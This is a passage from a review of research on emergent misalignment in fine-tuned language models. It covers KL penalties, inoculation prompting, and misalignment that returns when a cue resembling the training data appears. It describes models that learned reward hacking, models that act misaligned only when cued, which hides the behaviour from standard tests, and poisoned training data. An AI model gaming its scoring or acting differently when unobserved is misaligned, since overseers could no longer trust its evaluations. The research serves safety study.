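The method that worked was to penalise change in other domains directly. The loss had two parts. In symbols, taking the KL divergence in the direction used earlier, it is

L(θ) = − mean over M of log p_θ(y | x) + λ · mean over O of KL( p_old(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) ).

M is the set of bad medical examples, and O is a set of examples from other domains. p_θ is the model in training, and p_old is the original. The first part is cross-entropy, the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second part penalizes any departure from the original model on the examples in O, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. For one version of the experiment, the best λ was a million, so an average divergence of one millionth adds as much to the loss as one unit of cross-entropy on the medical data.

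The team built O to resemble M as closely as possible. They gave GPT-4o a medical question with its correct and incorrect answers, and asked for an example with the same structure in another domain, such as finance. A question about doubling the dose of a painkiller might become one about doubling a stake in a single company (this pair is invented). The two sets therefore differ mainly in subject. If O had consisted of short pieces of chat instead, the model could have kept the penalty low while giving bad advice in reply to any long, serious question.

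They computed the divergence on the incorrect answers in O as well as the correct ones. This holds the probability of each word in the incorrect answers, which a leaking model would write, at its original level, so it doesn't teach the model to give them. Mixing in good advice pulls the model towards the exact wording of the examples even where it already behaves well, while the KL penalty has no effect until the model starts to change.

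The team didn't train all the model's weights. They trained small additions to a frozen 48-layer model, most likely Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and attached each addition at layer 24. The simplest addition was a steering vector like the ones in the persona experiments, except that training found its values. The others were low-rank adapters, usually known as LoRA. A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices,

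W → W + BA.

The rank is the number of columns in B, and it limits how many independent directions the addition can change. The team used ranks of 1 and 32.

Training with the penalty produced models that gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but no misaligned answers to the general test questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, and a small adapter can represent it. The 65% figure matters as much as the absence of misaligned answers, because a method can also remove broad misalignment by preventing the model from learning the narrow behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a few shared directions in a model's activations throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour.

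The penalty also weakened the behaviour it was meant to confine. In a comment below the update, Turner notes that the general versions gave more bad advice on unseen medical questions than the narrow ones did. The 65% is the best result across several versions, so it doesn't show that the penalty left the behaviour at full strength. Soligo reports similar results with adapters on every layer.

Two other methods also produced narrow models, but with weak results. The first was to train repeatedly on a few examples, about four for the rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for the rank-32 one. The resulting models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin. With five examples, the rank-1 adapter sometimes became broadly misaligned. The second method, according to Soligo, was to move a single-layer adapter up to layer 29, 30 or 31, which also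 produced little bad medical advice.

### A zero that hid the general behaviour

A model could also score zero on the general questions with a smaller λ, but broad misalignment appeared when the team scaled up the trained update. Training had found the general solution, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to show in the score. The same thing happens in the two-parameter illustration. If training leaves the shared weight at 1, the rate on other inputs rises only from 1.8% to 4.7%, but multiplying the update by four raises it to 50%.

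With larger values of λ, scaling up the update did not bring out any broad misalignment, and the team went on to study those models. Any developer who trains an adapter can easily run this check by multiplying the adapter by a few constants and repeating the tests. It seems well worth doing before trusting a misalignment score of zero. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's behaviour and its internal state. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, the "toxic persona" feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

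### Three comparisons

The team now had narrow and general solutions that used the same kind of adapter, and could ask why ordinary training produces the general kind.

The team first measured how the loss on the medical data changed with the norm. They multiplied each trained addition by a range of constants, which changed its norm but not its direction. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm and fitted the medical data less well. Even when each solution was scaled to the norm that gave it the lowest loss, the general solutions still fitted the data better. The general solutions also moved the model about twice as far from the original, in KL divergence, as the narrow ones did, on both medical and general questions. The team tentatively suggests that the model already represents the concept of misalignment well, so a small push in that direction has an unusually large effect.

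Next they tested robustness by adding noise:

x' = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y.

Here x is the trained addition, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. If y has the same norm as x, so does x', so the noise changes the solution's direction but not its size. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. Gradient descent is noisy too, so it can more easily find and stay near a solution that tolerates small errors.

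Last, they took models that had learned the narrow solution and kept training them on the medical data alone, without the penalty. Both the steering vector and the LoRA adapters went back to the general solution.

A participant in the discussion argued that the first result was to be expected, because adding a second term to a loss usually worsens the fit to the first. That is a fair point about the loss figures, but it doesn't explain as well why the misalignment returned once the penalty was removed. Training could then have improved the fit to the medical data while leaving other behaviour unchanged, but the medical data alone were enough to restore the misalignment everywhere.

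If a developer later gives the model more medical training without the penalty, the misalignment could spread beyond medicine, even if the new data are no broader than the old. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) calls the defence fragile for this reason. But when the penalty was added to a model that was already generally misaligned, the model eventually learned the narrow solution.

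Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution without any penalty. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. None produced clearly better behaviour on general questions at the same or lower training loss. Although this experiment differed from the medical one, it suggests that adjusting the training schedule is not enough to find a narrow solution.

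### Does an imperfect gate explain it?

The general solution fits the medical data better than the narrow one, which is odd because a model that is bad about everything could, in principle, give the same medical answers as one that is bad only about medicine.

Turner suggested an explanation in the discussion. A narrow model needs something like a gate that makes it give bad advice only when the question is medical. If the gate occasionally misses a medical question, the model gives the bad answer in the training data a tiny probability, and the cross-entropy loss on that example is very high.

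Some invented numbers show how expensive. Suppose that a single word decides whether an answer is bad advice, and that the general model gives that word a probability of 0.6 on every medical question. Its loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The narrow model does better on the 95% of questions that it recognises as medical, with a probability of 0.7, but on the remaining 5% the probability is only 0.0001. The average probability is higher for the narrow model, at 0.665, and yet its average loss is worse:

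0.95 × 0.36 + 0.05 × 9.21 = 0.80.

With these probabilities, the narrow model has the higher loss even if its gate misses only 2% of medical questions. Turner wrote of this possibility, "I am not (yet) saying this is exactly what is happening".

Another participant objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions, and that a model could avoid the serious misses by treating doubtful questions as medical. It might then give some bad advice about dentistry, but it still wouldn't choose Hitler as a dinner guest.

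A reply based the argument on the model's confidence instead of its mistakes. If someone asks about a pain in the jaw, the model may be unsure whether the question is medical or dental, and whether the bad-advice rule covers dentistry. If it is 95% sure that the rule applies, it has to hedge. In the example above, the probability of the bad word would fall from 0.6 to 0.57, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05. A generally misaligned model has no reason to hedge, and its broader behaviour doesn't increase its loss on any example in the medical data.

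The objection still matters because, on the medical data alone, a gate that opens whenever there is doubt doesn't increase the loss. It does so only when the KL penalty covers closely matched non-medical questions, so hedging may explain the penalised model better than it explains ordinary training. Hedging also doesn't explain why the model became misaligned on general questions once the penalty was removed, when a slightly wider gate would have fixed the medical loss. Another participant offered a simpler explanation from experience, which is that models learn a change of personality from less data than an arbitrary rule, such as giving good answers only when the prompt contains a password.

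These accounts can be tested. If the gate matters, the narrow model's extra loss should come mostly from the questions that look least medical. Turner said the team had not yet included such experiments.

### Repeats and variations by other teams

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, ran the closest thing to an independent repeat. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on harmful medical advice and compared seven ways of protecting its general behaviour, using only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the bad medical advice. The two methods that best balanced learning the advice against staying aligned elsewhere were a KL penalty on the same examples and training on pairs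 of aligned and misaligned answers. No method removed the trade-off, although longer training with the KL penalty reduced it.

Kaczér and colleagues instead computed the KL divergence penalty on the bad medical examples themselves, so the penalty that limited leakage also worked against the intended change. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B beside those of the original experiment. The two teams used different models and data, so only comparisons between results from the same team are reliable.

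| Experiment | Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, Soligo and team | Ordinary | about 60% | about 40% |
| | Mixed with good advice, 1:12 | under 5% | 0% |
| | KL penalty on matched outside data | up to 65% | 0% |
| Kaczér and colleagues | Ordinary | 51.7% | 19.8% |
| | KL penalty on the medical data | 35.8% | 1.6% |
| | 5% random harmless examples added | 52.0% | 4.4% |
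| | 5% selected harmless examples added | 52.4% | 1.5% |

A penalty on the training data can block learning. Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on algebra in which the operators had swapped meanings. The model got 30% to 38% of the altered problems right without the penalty and at most 1% with it. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. A penalty applied only to examples outside the slice should interfere less with the new behaviour, because it doesn't directly oppose changes inside the slice.

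The last two rows of the table conflict with the earlier finding that mixing doesn't work. For the last row, Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did, and left out refusals. Careful selection may explain part of the difference, but even random examples did fairly well. Their model also leaked only half as much to begin with, and each figure comes from a single run. A low rate after mixing can also hide behaviour that returns with the right cue, so these results don't yet show that mixing can safely replace the penalty.

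### What the penalty protects

The evidence for the recipe comes mainly from Qwen models trained to do something harmful. The original models had learned to avoid that behaviour, and they seem to have already had a general version of it that training could readily bring out. For a harmless change, such as answering medical questions more directly, the general version may be weaker or stronger. The main results are also counts of misaligned answers, so they show little about forgetting.

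The zero on general questions also depends on a short list of prompts. The standard list in this field has eight. If a team sampled 50 answers to each and found nothing wrong in any of the 400, the true rate of faulty answers to those eight questions could still be about 0.7%, even if the answers were independent. The team would learn nothing about a ninth question of a different kind.

The penalty has a similar limit, because it acts only on the examples in O. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user's suggested answer was always right. The model became more likely to agree with wrong answers about mathematics, capital cities and medicine. They needed protective examples about greatest common divisors to stop it agreeing with wrong answers on that topic, because examples from more distant subjects didn't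 work.

They saw the same dependence in a toy task, where a model had to name a colour after reading a word and a position. They changed the correct colours only for words about positive emotions, and the model then got every other category wrong. When they added a few examples from another category to the training data, the model's accuracy recovered quickly on random strings of letters and most slowly on words about negative emotions, which were the closest to the words whose colours had changed.

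A set of matched finance questions would therefore not be enough for the medical assistant. The developer would also need examples of code, football and requests for malware, and many examples from just outside the border, such as questions about fuse boxes. Before using questions about a dog's tablets or a sore jaw, the developer would have to decide whether each belongs in M, where the answers should change, or in O, where they should not.

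## Using training prompts to choose which trait is learned

A KL penalty requires someone to write or collect examples from outside the slice. Inoculation prompting needs no extra examples, because it changes only the prompts that go with the training answers. It addresses a slightly different problem. Suppose a developer's best medical answers come from a forum whose doctors are direct but rude, and the developer wants the model to learn only the directness. Nearly every answer shows both traits, so removing the rude ones would leave almost nothing to train on.

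In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "Be rude to the user", to each training prompt, then leaves it out once the model is in use. Two teams introduced the idea independently in 2025, in papers with the same main title.

### Spanish and capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the method on two traits that are easy to tell apart. They took short maths problems and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from this data and kept them on general chat prompts that had nothing to do with maths. To teach it the capitals alone, the team

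1. left every question and answer as it was;
2. put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of each training example as a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message;
3. fine-tuned the model in the usual way;
4. tested it without that instruction.

The model then almost never answered in Spanish, but still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals. In GPT-4.1, the Spanish instruction also reduced the use of capitals, for reasons the team could not explain. This did not happen in Qwen2.5-7B.

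In a second test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the team added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. Adding the French instruction to only the French half likewise made it answer in Spanish.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on answers that cheat to get a good score, and on unpopular tastes in art and music. Using the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training substantially lowered broad misalignment in all three cases. The models still showed the narrow behaviour without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt described only the broad misalignment. This is close to the ideal result for a developer, who keeps the change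 on the intended inputs and removes most of the broader misalignment.

The content of the prompt mattered a great deal. A prompt that mentioned a hidden flaw in the code also worked, but a very similar one that said only that the model writes code did not. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment when the user had asked for insecure code for a class, and Tan and colleagues think this is because the request worked as an inoculation prompt.

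### Four tests on flawed data

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used small open models and training data with faults that a developer might plausibly miss.

| Training data | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Result of inoculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Correct programs | Passing only the test shown in the prompt | With two of four prompts, more correct programs than before training | 0.57 |
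| Restaurant reviews | Accurate ratings of sentiment | Higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | Best prompt regained most of the lost accuracy | 0.90 |
| Greatest common divisors | Correct answers | Agreeing with a user who is wrong | Less agreement with most prompts that called the user correct, usually at a small cost in accuracy | 0.57 |
| Reddit debates | Persuasive replies | Harassment | Less harassment with four of five prompts than with a safety instruction added only in use | 0.69 |

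The last column compares how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training with how well it later kept the model from learning that behaviour. A developer can therefore screen prompts without training a model on each, but this is only a rough guide. The coding figure comes from a different model, Mixtral, because none of the prompts made the main one, a raw Qwen model, cheat before training. Some of them inoculated it anyway. Small changes in wording could also make a prompt much less effective. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

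Wichers and colleagues list further limits. The developer has to know about the unwanted trait in advance. The method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and longer training sometimes weakened its effect.

### Why asking for a trait keeps it out

Both teams give the same explanation. If the prompt has already made Spanish likely, the weights have little left to learn about Spanish.

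The two-parameter illustration shows how large this effect could be. In it, the push on the shared weight *a* is proportional to one minus the current probability of the behaviour. If the instruction alone raises the probability of Spanish from 1.8% to 98.2%, that quantity falls from 0.982 to 0.018, and the push becomes about 55 times weaker. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the push towards capitals keeps its full strength. A weak push still adds up over many steps, which may be why longer training sometimes undid the protection.

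Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by training new associations into a model. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". Then they fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish, using one of the two names as the inoculation prompt. "You are Bob" limited how much the model learned to answer in Spanish about as well as a plain instruction to speak Spanish did. It had no such effect without the first round of training. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. The results support the idea that a prompt works through the behaviour the model already associates with it, but the strength of that association doesn't fully predict the effect.

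### When the wanted trait goes too

Riché and Warncke, two of Tan's co-authors, published a critique in 2026. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that any trait learned under a fixed training prompt can become tied to that prompt, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. If the prompt is then removed, all the traits weaken, and researchers may credit inoculation with an effect that comes from the change of prompt. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalisation.

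The two-parameter illustration also covers this case if *m* marks the presence of the training prompt instead of a medical question. The more prominent the prompt, the less of the behaviour remains without it. This holds whatever the prompt is about, and it applies to both the directness the developer wants and the rudeness.

To see how much this matters in practice, Riché and Warncke repeated and extended seven setups from the two original papers. These were Spanish and capitals, bad medical advice, insecure code, answers that cheat for a good score, the coding problems, the Reddit debates, and pairs of traits such as French and playfulness. As a control, they trained with irrelevant prompts, such as the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. These prompts weakened at least one trait in five of the seven setups. In the Spanish and capitals setup, both traits instead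 spread more widely. The coding problems gave no clear result on any of the questions.

Real inoculation prompts weakened the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one in six of the seven setups. Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so that no single wording appeared with every example. The wanted trait recovered at least partly in five setups. The unwanted trait stayed weak for a few pairs, such as French and playfulness, but in most cases it recovered too. In models trained on insecure code, the rephrasings eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment.

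A model trained on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model and describes it as a helpful assistant, showed significantly less emergent misalignment when the test prompt described it only as a helpful assistant. Since even a change between two harmless prompts had this effect, any experiment that trains under one prompt and tests under another could underestimate how far the trained behaviour spreads.

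Another fault identified in the critique is that a prompt asking for exactly what the dataset teaches can stop the model from learning anything. In Riché and Warncke's insecure-code setup, the only inoculation prompt that worked was of this kind. The prompt describing general malice failed, although it worked in Tan's experiments with GPT-4.1. Riché and Warncke used weaker models and trained each condition only once, so the failure may not generalise.

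They don't claim that conditionalisation explains the whole benefit of inoculation, and other evidence suggests it doesn't. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much less well than instructions describing the unwanted behaviour. Both the prompt's meaning and its mere presence have an effect, but nobody has a reliable way to separate the two.

### Inoculating only some of the examples

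If every example carries the same instruction, the data never show the wanted trait without it. One remedy is to leave the instruction off some examples, as Tan and colleagues did with the French half of their mixture. That is harder when nearly every answer shows both traits. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, including Riché, 2026) presents stratified inoculation prompting, a method for data in which only a few answers are clean, meaning that they show the wanted trait alone.

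The clean answers go with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. These prompts are neutral, make unrelated statements, or forbid the trait. The other answers keep the inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the team repeated them until they filled 25% of the training positions. They tested six pairs of traits on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and trained each version three times. One pair was French and capitals, and another was advice that depends on the patient's circumstances and dangerous medical advice.

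In every setup, when prompts didn't ask for the unwanted trait, it leaked less than after standard inoculation. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average, nearly as much as models trained on 20 times as many distinct clean answers. Emergent misalignment was lower than after standard inoculation in all three setups with harmful advice. In an earlier account by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, which covered five setups, average leakage matched that of models trained only on clean data. In the later paper, it was somewhat higher than in those models, so the method doesn't entirely replace clean data.

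To test whether the improvement came from the prompts or just from repeating the clean answers, the team also trained models on the same examples, repeated equally often, but with the inoculation prompt on all of them. Those models did better than standard inoculation and worse than the stratified version. Giving every clean answer the same helpful-assistant prompt preserved the wanted trait about as well as using varied prompts, but allowed more leakage.

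A developer with real data would have to decide which answers are clean. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues placed answers with both traits among the clean ones, leakage rose substantially, but inoculating clean answers by mistake had little effect on it. For the forum data, any answer that might be rude should therefore keep the inoculation prompt. The errors in this test were random, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss one kind of rudeness, such as sarcasm, which the model could then learn.

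### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

Riché and colleagues kept the principle of inoculation but removed the prompt. They use LoRA adapters instead, in three steps:

1. Train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. The examples can be about other subjects.
2. Attach this adapter, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on the data that show both traits.
3. Throw the first adapter away and use the model with the second.

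During the second step the model already shows the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. Training also uses no special prompt that the wanted trait could become tied to. In two further versions, extra trained parts called gates adjust the first adapter's strength for each input, and in one of these versions they also adjust the second adapter's.

The team compared the three versions with other methods in nine setups. The plain version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting did. The gated versions kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. On average, the three versions balanced the two goals better than the other methods did, but the margins of error were wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

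Adapters have a clearer advantage over prompts for traits that a prompt can't bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French, enciphered by shifting each letter along the alphabet. The model could not use the cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt failed to stop it from starting to learn the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw a plain French word in training. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it when asked, while an inoculation prompt again failed.

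Controls support the explanation. Training with a random adapter of the same size gave about the same results as ordinary training. An adapter for an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait in several setups, though much less than the matching adapter did. It also reduced the wanted trait. The team suggests that the traits had become tied to the presence of that adapter, as they can to a prompt.

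In the same comparison, a KL penalty on neutral examples did worst overall. The apparent conflict with Turner and Soligo's experiment arises because the two experiments count success differently. Riché and colleagues wanted one trait to spread to all kinds of prompts and the other to disappear, and a penalty on change outside the training data limits both changes. Turner and Soligo wanted the trained behaviour to stay within medicine, as the developer of the medical assistant does. Inoculation might remove the rudeness learned from the forum answers, but a method that preserves directness on all kinds of ordinary prompts would also preserve it on questions about fuse boxes.

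### Which context the model learns

A developer who wants to confine a trait to one context could use conditionalisation, though it is a problem for anyone who wants the trait to spread. The critique shows that models readily learn to behave one way in one context and another way elsewhere. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did this deliberately by training models to show the unwanted trait when the inoculation prompt included the right password, and adding clean examples with wrong passwords or none. In all six setups, the models showed far more of the trait with the right password than with any wrong or altered one tested. So models can learn a sharp boundary, at least when the training data include clean examples with prompts that nearly match the trigger.

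Without near misses, the model may pick up a different context from the one the developer intended. The switch between two harmless system prompts is one example, since nobody meant the model's name to matter. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which describes training with an invented word as the cue, reports that prompts negating the inoculation instruction often still brought out misaligned behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that suppressed behaviour returned most strongly on prompts that put the model in an internal state like the one it had been in during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the return better than similarity of wording or meaning, though the evidence is a correlation in two Qwen2.5 models.

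The medical training questions also have accidental features like these. If they are all long, polite and well punctuated, the model can fit them by answering long, polite questions directly. It would then give a direct answer to a well-written question about a fuse box, but not to the slang question about the toddler. To rule this out, the developer needs to include carelessly written medical questions with the new kind of answer and well-written non-medical questions with the old kind.

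## Mixed training data, and behaviour that returns with a cue

When a model has learned to link a behaviour to a feature of its training prompts, tests without that feature may miss the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that give misaligned answers only if the prompt contains a cue, meaning a feature that resembles the training data. They tested for this after three common remedies: mixing harmless examples with the harmful ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three reduced misalignment on standard questions, often to zero, but a cue could usually bring some of it back.

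### Poisonous fish recipes

In the simplest experiment, the team used a language model to write recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and the other recipes were safe. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

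For the test, they wrote a maritime version of each of the eight standard questions. A judge removed answers that were recipes, so a recipe for a poisoned dish could not count as broad misalignment.

With 20% poisonous recipes in its training data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But it gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% to one planning a seafood dinner with historical figures. The team sampled 100 answers per question, so the last figure may reflect only one or two answers. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether it repeats common falsehoods, was the same as before training.

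The change spread beyond the training examples in two ways. All the harmful examples were recipes, but the model applied what it had learned to the sea in general. Its behaviour there also went beyond poisoning food to giving bad advice about money and boredom, which the training data did not contain.

The two-parameter illustration can show why, with two more weights:

logit = −4 + a + r·R + s·F + t·R·F.

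R is 1 for recipes and F is 1 for anything about fish or the sea. The weight t affects only fish recipes, so training could confine the change by raising t alone. Suppose training stops when fish recipes have a logit of +4 and ordinary recipes are still at −4. The weights s and t have the same gradient on every training example, so they rise together and both end at 4, while a and r end at 0. A question about neither food nor the sea keeps its rate of 1.8%, but a question about a fishing trip has a logit of 0 and a rate of 50%. This happens because the ordinary recipes hold down a and r, but the data has no ordinary answers to questions about the sea to hold down s. The real rates were far below 50%, so the toy case explains only the direction of the effect.

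GPT-4.1 did worse. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions at any mixture, but its appendix reports that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several of them with only 10% poisonous recipes. The team also doesn't report how often the models poisoned new fish recipes, or how a model trained on safe fish recipes would answer the maritime questions. Without that control, it is harder to tell how much of the smaller effects comes from the poisonous recipes.

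### Insecure code mixed with chat

Harmful examples in a real dataset may look nothing like the harmless ones around them, so Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure-code dataset with ordinary requests for help and GPT-4.1's answers to them. They asked the resulting models the eight standard questions with no system prompt, then again with instructions in the system prompt to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. These instructions were harmless but resembled the training tasks. Another judge removed answers that contained substantial code.

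| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard questions | GPT-4o, with coding prompt | GPT-4.1, standard questions | GPT-4.1, with coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when only 10% of the training data was harmless chat, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, probably because those questions are also ordinary chat. With the coding prompt, it gave nearly as many misaligned answers when 20% of the data was insecure code as when 90% was.

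The cue had an effect even without mixing. In the original experiment, where GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone, prompts that resembled the coding tasks raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both the model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, much like the weights *a* and *b* in the two-parameter illustration. Mixing mostly removes the change in general tendencies.

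The effect appeared with more than one prompt and in more than one family of models. Placing a question inside the code for a small web application also increased misalignment, and a note that the user was a Python programmer increased it more moderately. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same pattern after training on insecure code mixed with chat. It did so again with bad security advice, where the cue was an innocent-looking request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

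More harmful data did not always make the cue more effective. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, misalignment under the coding prompt was highest at an intermediate mixture and then fell as the share of harmful data increased. To check this, the team trained six models at each of three mixtures, and the margins of error at the peak and the low point did not overlap. Averaging over eight questions can hide such differences.

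### Harmless training afterwards

A developer who finds misalignment after fine-tuning might try to remove it with more training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model.

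The team emphasises that misalignment persisted, but little of it remained. Most of what remained came from two of the eight questions, and even if all of it did, the rate on those two would average about 1.6%. Later training reduced the cued behaviour much more than mixing did, though the two experiments used different amounts of data, so the comparison isn't clean. If the narrow behaviour were wanted, it would also matter whether the later training erased it, but the team does not report how often these models still wrote insecure code.

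MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that more misalignment remained in a more realistic setting. Their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), studied models that had learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning, meaning that they exploited faults in the scoring to get credit for work they had not done properly. The models also became misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further training from human feedback on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests. But on some tests of agentic tasks, in which a model acts through software tools, as much as 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. The cue here was agentic work in general, which companies sell these models to do, rather than an odd phrase.

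### Cues in inoculated models

In the original insecure-code study, models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a class seemed to stay aligned. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on the same data, but put the standard questions inside a similar note about preparing class materials. Misaligned answers rose from nearly zero to 7.1%, even though the note said the answer would not intentionally contain errors. With the same note, the rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code. The rate was only 0.3% in GPT-4o, the model used for most of the original study's results, so the original finding holds up much better for that model.

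Inoculation prompts left a similar problem. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt from Tan's experiments. Without that prompt, the models again seemed mostly aligned, but they gave misaligned answers under some harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The highest rate of misaligned answers was 31% across all the prompts tested, which included the inoculation prompt itself. The same harmless prompts did not produce misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

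Another experiment used a dataset from the weird-generalisation study. It contains 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions paired with those 90 answers all ask for an unusual answer format. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format.

The team tried to prevent this with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It worked in nine of ten training runs, as long as the model had no system prompt. When the team restored the inoculation prompt, those models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced the persona 90% of the time in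 others that differed only in their random training seed.

A different inoculation prompt asked for answers that a well-known twentieth-century person might have given. Its effects were much narrower, and the Hitler persona returned only with that prompt or close paraphrases. So the wording of an inoculation prompt can affect how many other prompts later act as cues, but two examples are too few to show which wordings are safe.

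### The model's own answers and written reasoning

In those experiments, the training answers did not come from the model being trained. Answers sampled from the model itself, called on-policy data, should in theory suit inoculation well, because if the prompt already makes the model give these answers, training has little left to change.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and honest help with everything else. They also tested insecure code and bad security advice that the user requested for teaching. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions when the test prompt repeated the inoculation prompt or resembled the teaching request.

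| Training answers | Model | Answers from another model | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia, short prompt | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Wrong trivia, short prompt | Qwen3-32B | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| Wrong trivia, long prompt | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Wrong trivia, long prompt | Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Insecure code for a class | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Bad security advice for a workshop | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% | 0% |
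| Bad security advice for a workshop | Qwen3-32B | 3.3% | 1.3% |

On-policy data helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek but did little for Qwen on trivia. That may depend on the team's filter, which removed any answer containing a word that began with "a" so that the data would differ a little from what the model normally writes. With another filter, Qwen's rate was 11.5% when trained on the other model's answers and 2.3% when trained on its own.

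The team also ranked wrong answers from five models by how likely the model in training was to write them. When training included the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek's cued misalignment was 0.2% with the most likely answers and 8.7% with the fourth most likely. Without that prompt in training, the rate was between 17.9% and 24.9% for every set of answers. This supports the theory, since likely answers reduced misalignment only when training included a prompt requesting them.

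Including written reasoning in the training data may also help. DeepSeek's misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 3.1% after training on wrong answers with the reasoning that led to them, and 6.3% after training on the same answers without the reasoning. The paper also compares these figures with the 18.4% in the table, but that result came from a separate set of answers, so part of the drop from 18.4% may have other causes. Reasoning did not help in Qwen, where the rate was 17.0%.

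These results may explain why inoculation worked better at Anthropic, where it reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic's models trained on their own answers and wrote out their reasoning. But the Anthropic team also tested without the inoculation prompt, the condition in which inoculated models look best. The later study didn't include full reinforcement learning, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

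### A cue can be enough without harmless data

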